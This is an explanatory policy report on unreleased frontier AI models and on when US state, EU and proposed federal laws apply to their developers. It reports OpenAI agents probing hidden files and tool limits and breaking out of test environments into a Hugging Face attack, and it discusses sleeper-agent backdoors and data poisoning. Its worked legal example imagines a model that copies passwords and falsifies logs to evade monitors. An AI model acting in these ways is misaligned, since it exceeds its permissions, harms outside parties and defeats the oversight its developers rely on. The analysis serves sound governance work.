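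There is no well-documented case of an insider using an unreleased frontier model for anything of this kind. The evidence shows only that the opportunity exists. AI companies have helpful-only models and can direct huge amounts of AI labour at a single aim, as OpenAI reportedly did when it ran 10,000 AI systems on one mathematical problem. But a coup would require much more than the ability to prove theorems, including weapons or control of the systems that direct them. Stix and colleagues explicitly limit their argument to highly advanced future systems.

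Competition and leaks currently make it hard for an AI company to become dominant in secret. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google release models of similar ability within months of one another, and more than two dozen people told Axios about internal debates. Both checks could weaken if a company automated more of its research, because fewer employees would need to know what it was doing and its lead might grow. Stix and colleagues propose that companies give access only to people who need it and set up two internal bodies to oversee how staff use the models. These measures would help against a rogue employee, but much less against executives who appoint the overseers.

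### AI that speeds up AI research

Developers use their models to write code, run experiments and prepare training data for the next model. A model that is better at this work can help produce its successor faster. This would endanger outsiders indirectly, by moving internal models further ahead of public ones and leaving less time to test each model, protect it or write rules for it. If the pace of progress doubled, a six-week wait before release would mean a gap of about 3.5 points on Epoch's index instead of 1.7.

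Flaws could also spread from one model to the next. In 2024 researchers showed they could create "sleeper agents", models that pass safety tests but misbehave under specific conditions. In a 2023 study, researchers manipulated a model's output with as few as 100 planted training examples. AI Frontiers warns that if a saboteur corrupted a model that helps train others, the flaw could reach all its successors. This could also happen without a saboteur. During one of the training runs behind the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools, and training then reinforced the behaviour. People were in charge of that training and still didn't catch the problem in time.

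By Anthropic's count, Claude, under human supervision, led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures, so the exact numbers deserve some caution, but only a very large error could explain an increase of that size.

Yet Anthropic did not find that its pace of progress had doubled in any sustained way. The two findings are compatible. Suppose that a project takes 100 days, and that AI takes over 26 days of the work and finishes it instantly. The other 74 days remain, so the project goes only

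100 / 74 ≈ 1.35

times as fast. To double the speed AI would have to take over at least half of the work, even if it needed no time at all to do it. The real limit could be higher, since Claude also assists with work that it doesn't lead, or lower, since researchers have to check what it does and wait for chips to run experiments.

For AI research to accelerate without further help, each improvement must lead to another at least as large. Suppose a new model raises research output by 10%, and the extra research leads to further gains, each half the size of the one before. The gains are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, and their total levels off at 20%. If each gain were as large as the one before, the total would grow without limit. Cunningham and co-authors estimate that the feedback loops are still too weak for this to happen.

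The evidence suggests that who does the research is changing rapidly, while its speed has changed much less. The modest change in speed alone shouldn't be very reassuring, because AI's share of the work rose from almost nothing to a quarter within six months. If that share passes a half, the arithmetic above will no longer rule out a doubling of research speed. Outsiders would probably learn of an acceleration late, since the relevant figures come from the company.

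### Whether the company can switch the model off

An unreleased model might still seem easier to control than a public one, because it has a few thousand expert users instead of a billion strangers and the company can stop it at any moment.

An unreleased model is in some ways easier to contain than a public one. When OpenAI realised what its agents had done, it began to stop the tests, deactivated the research model, encrypted its weights and restricted researchers' access. It had no customers to warn, and no outside businesses depended on the model. Recalling a public product would have been slower, and nobody can recall an open-weight model.

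But a company can only stop a problem it knows about. The first message on the agents' board dates from 12 May, and OpenAI did not start shutting down the tests until 19 July, 68 days later. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company had missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack on its own servers. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the attack had affected its own data. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked for some credentials to be cancelled and found that they already had been.

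The number of human users is also a poor guide to how much activity they have to watch, because a few researchers can start a test with thousands of agents. No team can read billions of runs. When Anthropic searched its 481 million transcripts, an initial scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed more closely. Human experts still decide how to respond to warnings, but they increasingly depend on other models to produce them.

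An off switch is less useful against the other routes. METR notes that ending internal use stops the harm from that use, but stolen weights keep working wherever the thief runs them. An insider who misuses a model may be one of the people who decide whether to turn it off. A company that uses a model to get ahead in research loses some of its lead whenever it turns the model off. A developer will sometimes accept that loss. OpenAI delayed its frontier reinforcement-learning runs after July, although Hugging Face had already made the attack public by then.

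## How laws decide which developers are covered

A law meant to prevent harm from unreleased models has to identify the companies that build them before there is any product to inspect. Legislators have mostly relied on the amount of computation used to train a model and the company's revenue. Both are fairly easy to state but only loosely related to how dangerous a model is.

### Why legislators aim at a few large companies

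California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and has since inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). The act opens with the legislature's reasons, reproduced in AGORA's unofficial copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Lawmakers worried that advanced AI could lead to hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. They wanted warning of serious risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, called the law "commonsense guardrails to understand and reduce risk" (quoted in *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, United States Studies Centre).

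The act addresses "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The risk can come from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model, so even a model with no customers can pose a catastrophic risk.

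Large developers can also afford to comply. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, partly to keep the heavier duties on "well-resourced frontier developers". Training a model with 10²⁶ operations, the law's threshold, is expensive. If one chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, the run takes about 28 million chip-hours, which would cost about $56 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. Writing and publishing safety documents should cost little by comparison.

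Khan (2026) counts only roughly five frontier labs in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. When SB 53 was new, outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded its compute threshold, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

Legislators also spared smaller firms to get the bill passed. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB53 APCP Analysis September 2025* (2025) lists raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". The $500 million figure therefore looks more like a political compromise than an estimate of the revenue at which a developer becomes dangerous.

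A revenue test would not necessarily exclude universities, because a large one can take in more than $500 million a year. In practice, the cost of training a frontier model keeps them out. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research.

California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller developers, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state might then need another law.

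### What the statutes count

The EU AI Act has the lowest compute threshold and no revenue test. The European Commission's *Article 51* sets out when a general-purpose model counts as having "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for its developer. According to Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

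SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a frontier developer as a company that trains one. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same figure, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* points out. President Trump has since revoked the order. Most of SB 53's requirements apply only to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

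Revenue from any source counts. A technology company that earns its money from advertising meets the revenue test even if its AI loses money, and it can't avoid coverage by moving its AI laboratory into a subsidiary with no income.

Neither test requires a developer to have released a model. SB 53's definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who has "initiated the training of" a frontier model and intends to use enough computation, so the law can cover a company from the first day of a training run.

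New York's original RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, instead applied to companies that had spent over $100 million on computation to train frontier models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Hochul signed it on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains that the amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue test. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adopted the same two thresholds.

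Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft federal bill based on a framework it published in June 2026. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework would cover only developers that build very large models and have either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion.

| Law or proposal | Test for the model | Test for the company |
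|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | None |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Revenue above $500 million, for most duties |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Revenue above $500 million, for most duties |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Revenue above $500 million, for most duties |
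| Anthropic's June 2026 framework | "Very large" | AI revenue above $500 million or AI research spending above $1 billion |

A spending test matters for unreleased models because a company can build such a model without selling anything. Suppose a start-up raises $5 billion from investors, spends it on training and keeps the model for its own research. Under the three state laws, the start-up would be a frontier developer but not a large one, however capable its model was. Anthropic's framework would treat the start-up like its biggest competitors. The state tests also use the previous year's revenue, so a fast-growing company can have up to a year before the heavier duties begin.

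A state also has to find out which companies meet the tests. Kwon and Casper note that California has no register of them. New York will require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement and renew it every two years. Illinois will require one every year and publish a list of the companies that have filed. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, so a model that a company trains and uses entirely in California could remain outside it until somebody in New York uses the model.

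### A model close to the threshold

The rule of six operations per weight per token gives a quick estimate of which laws apply to a model:

C = 6ND,

where C is training compute, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A hypothetical model with 400 billion active parameters, trained on 40 trillion tokens, takes

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That is almost ten times the EU's threshold but 4% below California's.

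If the developer then uses another 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.01 × 10²⁶ and the model becomes a frontier model in California. SB 53 includes in the total the compute used for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The New York and Illinois laws use the same wording.

With a margin this small, whether a developer is covered can depend on which operations are counted. During reinforcement learning, a model generates attempts, using about two operations per parameter per token, and then learns from them, using about six. If it learns from every attempt, generating them accounts for a quarter of the computation. A developer that left out this step would report a total of 9.975 × 10²⁵, just below the threshold. The natural reading of SB 53 is that both steps count, since the model can't learn from attempts it hasn't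 made, but the text is not explicit. An outsider who has to guess the parameter count N and token count D from a model's price and speed could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

According to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, opponents argued that small firms building on large open models could fall under the bill's definition of a frontier developer. In California and New York, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, the full amount of computation, so a small firm that fine-tunes a downloaded model should not be covered. Illinois's shorter definition leaves more room for doubt, though a firm with revenue below $500 million would still avoid most of the duties.

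### What training compute misses

The best-known criticism of compute thresholds is Sara Hooker's 2024 paper *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Hooker, who then led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion parameters. Within about a year, much smaller models outperformed it, including a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters that, by the 6ND rule, took roughly a fifth as much computation to train. Hooker also objected that governments had chosen their thresholds without good evidence of what models above them would do. She recommended thresholds that change with the technology and an index that combines several measures of risk.

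More efficient training makes a fixed threshold less useful every year. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* puts the usual doubling time for efficiency at 16 months. At that rate, after about four and a half years, a developer could use 10²⁵ operations to match a model that had taken 10²⁶ to train. California's law would apply to the older model but not the new one. The computation needed can fall even between one company's successive models, as it probably did from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

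Distillation creates another gap. Suppose the developer in the example above uses its large model to generate 10 trillion tokens of text, then trains a student model with 40 billion active parameters on them. The student's own training takes 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below every threshold. Generating the text takes another 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The EU AI Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, say that generating synthetic data counts towards the total, which would bring it to 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the EU threshold. SB 53 does not mention synthetic data, but even if California counted it, the total would be about a tenth of the state's threshold. If regulators also counted the large model's training, the student would exceed both thresholds.

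The New York State Senate's 2025 bill defined "knowledge distillation", and the version Governor Hochul first signed covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computation. The amended law has no such provision. The sponsors of California's SB 53 also removed models below the compute threshold when they narrowed their bill.

Companies can also distil models that belong to someone else. Dwarkesh argues in *The sample efficiency black hole* that lagging developers catch up easily because most progress comes from better data, which they can extract from a competitor's public API. If he is right, a company could get close to the frontier without training a model that meets the legal definition, though it couldn't distil a model that its competitor keeps private.

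Nor do the thresholds count thinking time, which AI companies can give their own models in far larger amounts than customers can buy.

### The veto of SB 1047

California debated size thresholds before it passed SB 53. Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of what the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called "especially advanced AI systems" to assess those systems' risks. The final version covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train, with separate criteria for fine-tuned versions.

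Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold and adds a test of the company's size. His objection to SB 1047 applies to SB 53 as well, but the consequences of meeting the definition are different. Wiener describes SB 1047 as a liability law and SB 53 as a transparency law. A badly placed threshold does less damage when the companies above it mainly have to publish and report information.

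### Compute as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, acknowledges that training compute is an imperfect guide to risk, but argues that regulators could use it to decide which models to examine more closely. Under this approach, further evidence, such as tests of what the model can do, should then determine which precautions its developer must take.

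Compute has practical advantages as a legal threshold. A company can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. Outsiders can check it to some extent, because large training runs need many chips. Training also costs more as compute rises, so a high threshold exempts developers with little money. When the Department of Technology recommends new definitions under SB 53, it must likewise consider whether a company could tell in advance if the law applies to it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders could verify the result.

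Hooker's examples are a weaker objection to a threshold used as a first filter than to one used as a final test. If the filter includes a weak, inefficient model, the developer does some unnecessary paperwork. Missing a dangerous model is more serious, but efficiency gains don't bring the strongest models below the threshold as long as their developers keep using more compute, and developers usually put the savings into a better model. The models missed are more likely to come from developers some way behind, or to be small models distilled from large ones. The leading companies will often have tested similar abilities by then, although those tests don't make the smaller models safe.

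The criteria for coverage need regular adjustment. The European Commission can change the EU threshold through delegated acts, without a new law. In California, an earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer, but legislators removed that power. The Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. Singer and colleagues list which companies to cover among the questions California still faces in carrying out the law.

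### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that a law should apply to a company because of its overall position as a leading AI developer. They suggested spending on AI research and development as one possible trigger. Regulators could then look at how a covered company ran its whole operation, rather than at each model that passed a technical threshold.

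Regulating companies rather than individual models suits unreleased models well. Weak security or poor control of agents can affect any model a company has, including experimental ones below 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI missed several warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face, so the failure wasn't confined to the model. A regulator may also know which companies are building frontier AI without knowing what they have built. Kwon and Casper note that registration in New York will identify developers but not their internal systems.

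Research spending includes failed experiments, distillation and the computation used to generate synthetic data, all of which a count based on the final training run can miss. It also rises when a company uses more computation for reasoning research. Spending would therefore have been a better guide to OpenAI's position in 2025 than GPT-5's training compute.

The main weakness is that a company's budget is poor evidence about any particular model. A business might spend $1 billion on harmless recommendation software, while a small team steals or downloads a powerful model and removes its safeguards. Lawmakers would have to define AI research narrowly enough to exclude the recommendation software, and companies would then have a reason to classify some of their AI research spending as something else. Lawmakers would also need a separate law to cover the small team.

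The American states already combine the two approaches. Training compute brings a company under the law, and revenue determines whether it has the full set of duties. Anthropic's framework would keep this combination and add spending as an alternative to revenue. It would put more weight on the company than SB 53 does, but would still cover only companies that train very large models. Anthropic and Ball, who now works at OpenAI, both have an interest in how such laws turn out.

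### Testing what a model can do

A capability test would measure danger more directly than size or spending. The EU AI Act bases coverage on a model's capabilities, which it presumes are high enough if training compute is above a set threshold. When the Commission designates a model, it also considers factors such as benchmark results, whether the model can handle several kinds of data, and how many businesses and people use it. User numbers aren't useful for assessing a model that only the developer's staff can use, so the Commission would have to rely on the other factors.

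A developer can estimate a model's compute before training, but it has to train at least part of the model before it can test what the model does. If the law applied only after a failed safety test, the company might by then have stored the weights without adequate security or given the model dangerous permissions. A company could also try to avoid the law by testing its model badly. Even when a company tests in good faith, the results can be harder to interpret because recent Claude models sometimes suspect that they are being tested.

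Khan examined OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law and found that experts have not agreed on how to test for the risks it covers, including loss of control and AI that improves itself. The blueprint does not define "severe risk", although several of its provisions depend on the term. It promises to protect start-ups, but Khan warns that audits and tests could act as a "tollbooth" just as a start-up tries to reach the frontier. The number of start-ups affected would depend on a threshold that OpenAI left undefined.

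### Limits based on perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that lies between compute and capability. His essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* recommends that companies compare their models by how well they predict text, and that they agree on limits tied to the result.

The calculation uses text that the model did not see during training. At each position the tester notes the probability, pᵢ, that the model gave to the token that actually came next. For a text of n tokens,

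log-perplexity = −(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ,

and perplexity is e raised to that power. If a model always gives the right token a probability of one half, its log-perplexity is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2. It is as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. A lower score means better predictions.

Pachocki published several of OpenAI's own scores. The perplexities and probabilities below follow from them by arithmetic, assuming natural logarithms.

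| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Abilities Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A 2026 model | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | Major results in mathematics |
| Next range | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50–51% | Unknown |

Pachocki argues that important new abilities appeared with these seemingly small improvements, and that nobody could have predicted which score would bring which ability. He expects more surprises between 0.68 and 0.70. He wants developers to agree on how to evaluate models in that range by the time anyone first uses them, including the developers' own staff. He also proposes a limit that no company would cross until researchers reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as finding a replacement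 for reading a model's written reasoning.

One clear advantage of perplexity over compute is that it falls when a developer uses a more efficient training method, even if the amount of computation stays the same. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who preferred perplexity to compute for this reason. A developer can also measure it during pretraining, long before a release. OpenAI's chart includes an internal model with a better score than GPT-6.2, which gives outsiders a rare measurement of a model they can't use.

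Scores are harder to compare between companies because OpenAI calculated its own on internal code that other developers don't have. Models also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well overall, with a total loss of 80. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their log-perplexities are 0.8 and 1.0. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead would fix this, but a model trained on text similar to the passage would still have an advantage. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's AI chief has said that the labs' scores are not directly comparable, and Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

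Pachocki acknowledges the problem of comparison and that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from reasoning. The second weakness is serious for a legal threshold. According to thezvi, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart, because most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning. They would have counted as nearly the same model under a limit based only on perplexity. Scores also can't fall below some minimum, since no model can predict every token with certainty, but nobody knows what that minimum is. Pachocki expects smaller improvements to bring larger gains in ability as models approach it, so the spacing between successive limits would need to shrink. He has not yet proposed a number for the first limit.

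## Which legal duties begin before release

A law that covers developers must also specify when each duty begins. Under product law, duties usually begin at sale, so prototypes that stay in the workshop don't need inspection. Some industries face earlier checks. Kwon and Casper point out that American drug companies must submit trial protocols to the Food and Drug Administration before and during testing, and that federal inspectors work on site at nuclear plants.

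AI laws differ on whether a developer's duties begin before it releases a model. California and New York require a public report only at release, but impose other duties that cover internal use and accidents. The EU AI Act uses terms from product law, and lawyers have not settled whether those terms cover a model that only the developer's staff use. Some bills in Congress would apply only when a company releases a model.

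### California and New York

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kwon and Casper found that the two laws have nearly identical rules on internal use. They wrote in January 2026, two months before New York's governor signed the final amendments, so some New York details may have changed.

Both laws define "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party. A developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new frontier model, so a model that only employees use never needs one. SB 53's definition also excludes giving a model to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it, such as inviting METR to test it. Giving Claude Mythos 5.2 to approved organisations for their own work still counts as deployment.

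Large frontier developers have further duties that don't depend on deployment. Each must publish a frontier AI framework, a document that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover internal use, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". It must also explain how the company reviews its assessments when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally", and how it decides whether a model has changed enough to require new disclosures. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days.

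Every three months the developer also sends the state a confidential summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services in California and to an office within the Department of Financial Services in New York.

Critical safety incidents have shorter reporting deadlines. California requires a report within 15 days and New York within 72 hours. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must state whether the incident involved internal use.

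SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of the weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about also counts. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls or monitoring counts if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. By this definition, OpenAI might not have had to report the attack on Hugging Face or the Medicare breach, because nobody is known to have been hurt in either and the damage was far below $1 billion. The company would have had to report them only if it judged that its agents' behaviour met the test for deception.

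Neither state defines "extensively internally". The phrase could refer to the number of employees using the model, how much they use it, its access to other systems or how much the company relies on its work. Internal use often grows gradually, which can make it hard to say when it became extensive. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes giving staff several snapshots during late training, "with increasingly broad uptake as time went on".

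Kwon and Casper call the missing definition a critical ambiguity, but it is a little less important than that because only the review before extensive use depends on it. The risk plan, the summaries and the incident reports refer simply to internal use. A company could still delay some disclosure by describing early use as an experiment, because it has nothing to summarise until it has assessed the model.

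### What the EU AI Act counts as use

Two terms from product law determine when the AI Act applies. "Placing on the market" means making an AI system or general-purpose model available on the EU market for the first time as part of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. "Putting into service" means supplying an AI system for its first use, to someone else or "for own use in the Union".

The EU AI Act covers systems that a company places on the market or puts into service, but it mentions models only in connection with placing on the market. If a developer gives its Paris staff an internal coding assistant, it has arguably put a system into service for its own use, but it is not clear that it has placed the underlying model on the market.

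Pistillo argues that the act usually covers the model too. To do useful work, a model needs tools, permissions and connections to the company's servers, and adding these turns it into an AI system. When staff in the EU start using the system, the company has put it into service. Under Recital 97 of the act, when a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". The duties for models would then apply, even though no customer has used the model.

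The EU's AI Act may also apply to unreleased models for other reasons. The European Commission's guidelines list a model "used for internal processes" as an example of a model placed on the market. The act also applies to foreign companies when people in the EU use a system's output. That could include a researcher in Paris reading the results of an experiment that a model ran in California.

However, Recital 97 also contains the best argument against coverage. It says the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, provided that these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could say this describes its research agent. The reply is that an agent that helps build the next commercial model is essential to a product. The recital also says that models with systemic risk should always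 be subject to the relevant duties. A recital can help a court interpret an article but can't override it, and the articles are less helpful to Pistillo's case. One of them defines a general-purpose model in a way that excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Pistillo himself says the question remains open.

The act also exempts some research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a system into service or places it on the market, which would cover at least some training work. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems that a company builds and uses only for scientific research and development. This second exemption does not cover all AI research, because a recital distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which stays within the act once a system is in service.

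The EU AI Act does not define scientific research, so Pistillo's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (Apollo Research, 2025) draws on EU chemicals law. That law treats work as scientific research if it takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance a year. It treats scaling up a production process as product-oriented. By analogy, a small model that researchers train to deceive in order to study deception would be exempt, while a model that makes the company's training runs more efficient would not. The paper acknowledges that the comparison has limits. CERN's Large Hadron Collider is scientific research on an enormous scale, and the Commission might decide that large AI research projects qualify too. Purpose is also hard to use as a test, since a discovery from basic research may end up in the next product.

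The earliest duty in the EU AI Act is to notify the Commission. Under Article 52, a provider must do so within two weeks after its model meets the condition for systemic risk, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. Companies plan their training compute in advance, so the deadline can pass before training ends. But the act defines a provider as a company that places a model on the market or puts a system into service, so a developer that planned to do neither could argue that it had no duty to notify.

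Companies that choose to sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose models promise to assess and reduce systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle", and to develop or use a model only if they find its risks acceptable. They define "acceptable" themselves, which could allow a company to treat its offices as a low-risk setting. They must also report serious incidents involving models they have not released. The detailed Model Report, which contains test results and descriptions of capabilities, is due only when the company places the model on the market. Kwon and Casper note that when a model is purely internal, regulators mainly get a general description of the company's procedures. The code applies only to models that the act already covers, so it can't settle whether the act covers internal models.

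### One model under three laws

A hypothetical developer is based in San Francisco and has offices in New York and Paris. It is large enough that the full duties apply to it in both states, and it has signed the EU code. On 1 February 2027 it starts training a model with help from engineers in New York. The training will use well over 10²⁶ operations. On 14 June the developer gives staff in all three offices access to the model.

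On 10 July, while doing ordinary research work, the model copies some passwords and falsifies its activity logs to hide this from the company's monitors. The company finds out at noon that day and concludes that the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Nobody is hurt, and the company never releases the model. The company sends its regular summaries at the end of each calendar quarter.

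| Date in 2027 | California | New York | EU, if the act covers internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 1 February | Published framework | Published framework and a disclosure statement that registers the company | None |
| By 15 February | None | None | Notification to the Commission |
| By 14 June | Review of risk assessments before extensive internal use | The same review | Duties for models with systemic risk, including a Model Report under the code |
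| 30 June | Confidential summary | Confidential summary | None |
| 13 July, noon | None | Incident report | None |
| 25 July | Incident report | None | None |
| 30 September | Confidential summary | Confidential summary | None |

The code would also require an incident report if the events of 10 July were serious enough. The 15 February date assumes that the company did not know how much compute it would use until training began. If it had known in December, the two weeks would have started then.

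The company never has to publish a transparency report in either state, so people outside the company could read its general framework but not a report on this model.

The main California duty in July was to report the incident under SB 53. That duty would probably not have applied if the model had broken into another company's server without deceiving its own developer and nobody had been injured, even though the other company would have had more reason to complain.

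The deadlines run from the day the company learns of the incident, so slow detection would delay them. OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach 54 days after it happened. The same delay here would move the discovery to 2 September, New York's deadline to 5 September and California's to 17 September.

### Where the rules leave gaps

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in the rules on internal use. The scope of the rules is unclear, companies assess models at fixed times even though the models keep changing, and regulators lack the information to know what to ask about. All three gaps appear in the example, but they are not equally serious everywhere.

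Unclear scope weakens the rules most in the EU, because the company can ignore nearly everything in the right-hand column if the act does not cover internal use. In the two states, it mainly affects the June review. Suppose 50 researchers used an early version of the model in April and 400 in May, before 5,000 employees got it in June. The company could plausibly say that extensive use began in any of those months.

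The timing of assessments is a problem in all three places. Suppose the model could read code but not start training runs when the company reviewed it in June, and the company let it start them on 5 July. The company's own framework determines whether that change needs a new disclosure. If no new disclosure is needed, the next summary is due on 30 September, 87 days after the change. A series of small changes can also add up to a large one without any of them counting as material.

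Three months between summaries is a long time at the current pace. Pistillo cites a May 2026 METR report finding that companies' best internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones. If a model is used internally for two months, both the start of that use and the public launch could fall between two summaries.

The EU code handles changes better on paper. It requires signatories to update a Model Report when a model's capabilities change materially, and it lists access to extra tools as one possible cause. But the company still decides whether a change has seriously weakened its case that the model is safe, and regulators have no independent way to check.

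The lack of information is the hardest gap to close. New York would know about the company from its disclosure statement, but wouldn't know this model existed. The June summary would contain the company's conclusions without the test data behind them. A regulator might not learn anything specific about the model until the incident report, which the company would file only because it had noticed the deception and classified it as critical.

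An earlier Senate proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, shows why the power to demand information isn't enough. It would let the Department of Energy ask developers for code, training data and weights. But the department would first have to know which company to ask, and it would have no reason to ask about a model kept in-house. The bill's ban on deploying without complying would not apply to such a model either, because the bill defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody.

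Kwon and Casper suggest that laws could be based on what a model does, such as work the company relies on, rather than on whether the company calls it research. This would cover the June use in the example, but regulators would depend on the company to describe the work honestly. Another option is to measure the computation the company uses to run the model.

Suppose a law set a threshold of 10²³ operations of internal use. If 5,000 employees each used 10 million tokens a week, a model with 200 billion active parameters would reach it in five weeks, and one with 2 trillion in half a week. A regulator could check a count of operations more easily than a description of the work, but the count would be a poor guide to risk, since a short session with access to the company's servers could do more harm than weeks of summarising documents.

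### Bills in Congress and the June executive order

Congress had not passed any of the main federal proposals by early December 2026. In the table, the July example is the hypothetical model that deceived its developer.

| Proposal | What triggers its duties | Effect in the July example | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Training, internal use, incidents and release | Regular summaries, an incident report and possibly an emergency order | Referred to House committees; one of its authors is rewriting it |
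| American AI Security Act | Release | None | Referred to House committees |
| Executive order of 2 June | Sharing a model with outside partners | None | Signed, but companies take part voluntarily |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Advanced development and release | Training might never have started | Introduced in both chambers in September |

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed rules on internal use. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July (Office of Rep. Obernolte, press release, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The House referred it to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

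Much of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) resembles SB 53. Large developers would have to publish a framework and send the Department of Commerce a summary of risks from internal use every three months, or on another agreed schedule. They would also have to register before developing or operating a frontier model. The bill would require a company's framework to cover the decision to use a model internally at all, which avoids the argument about what "extensively" means.

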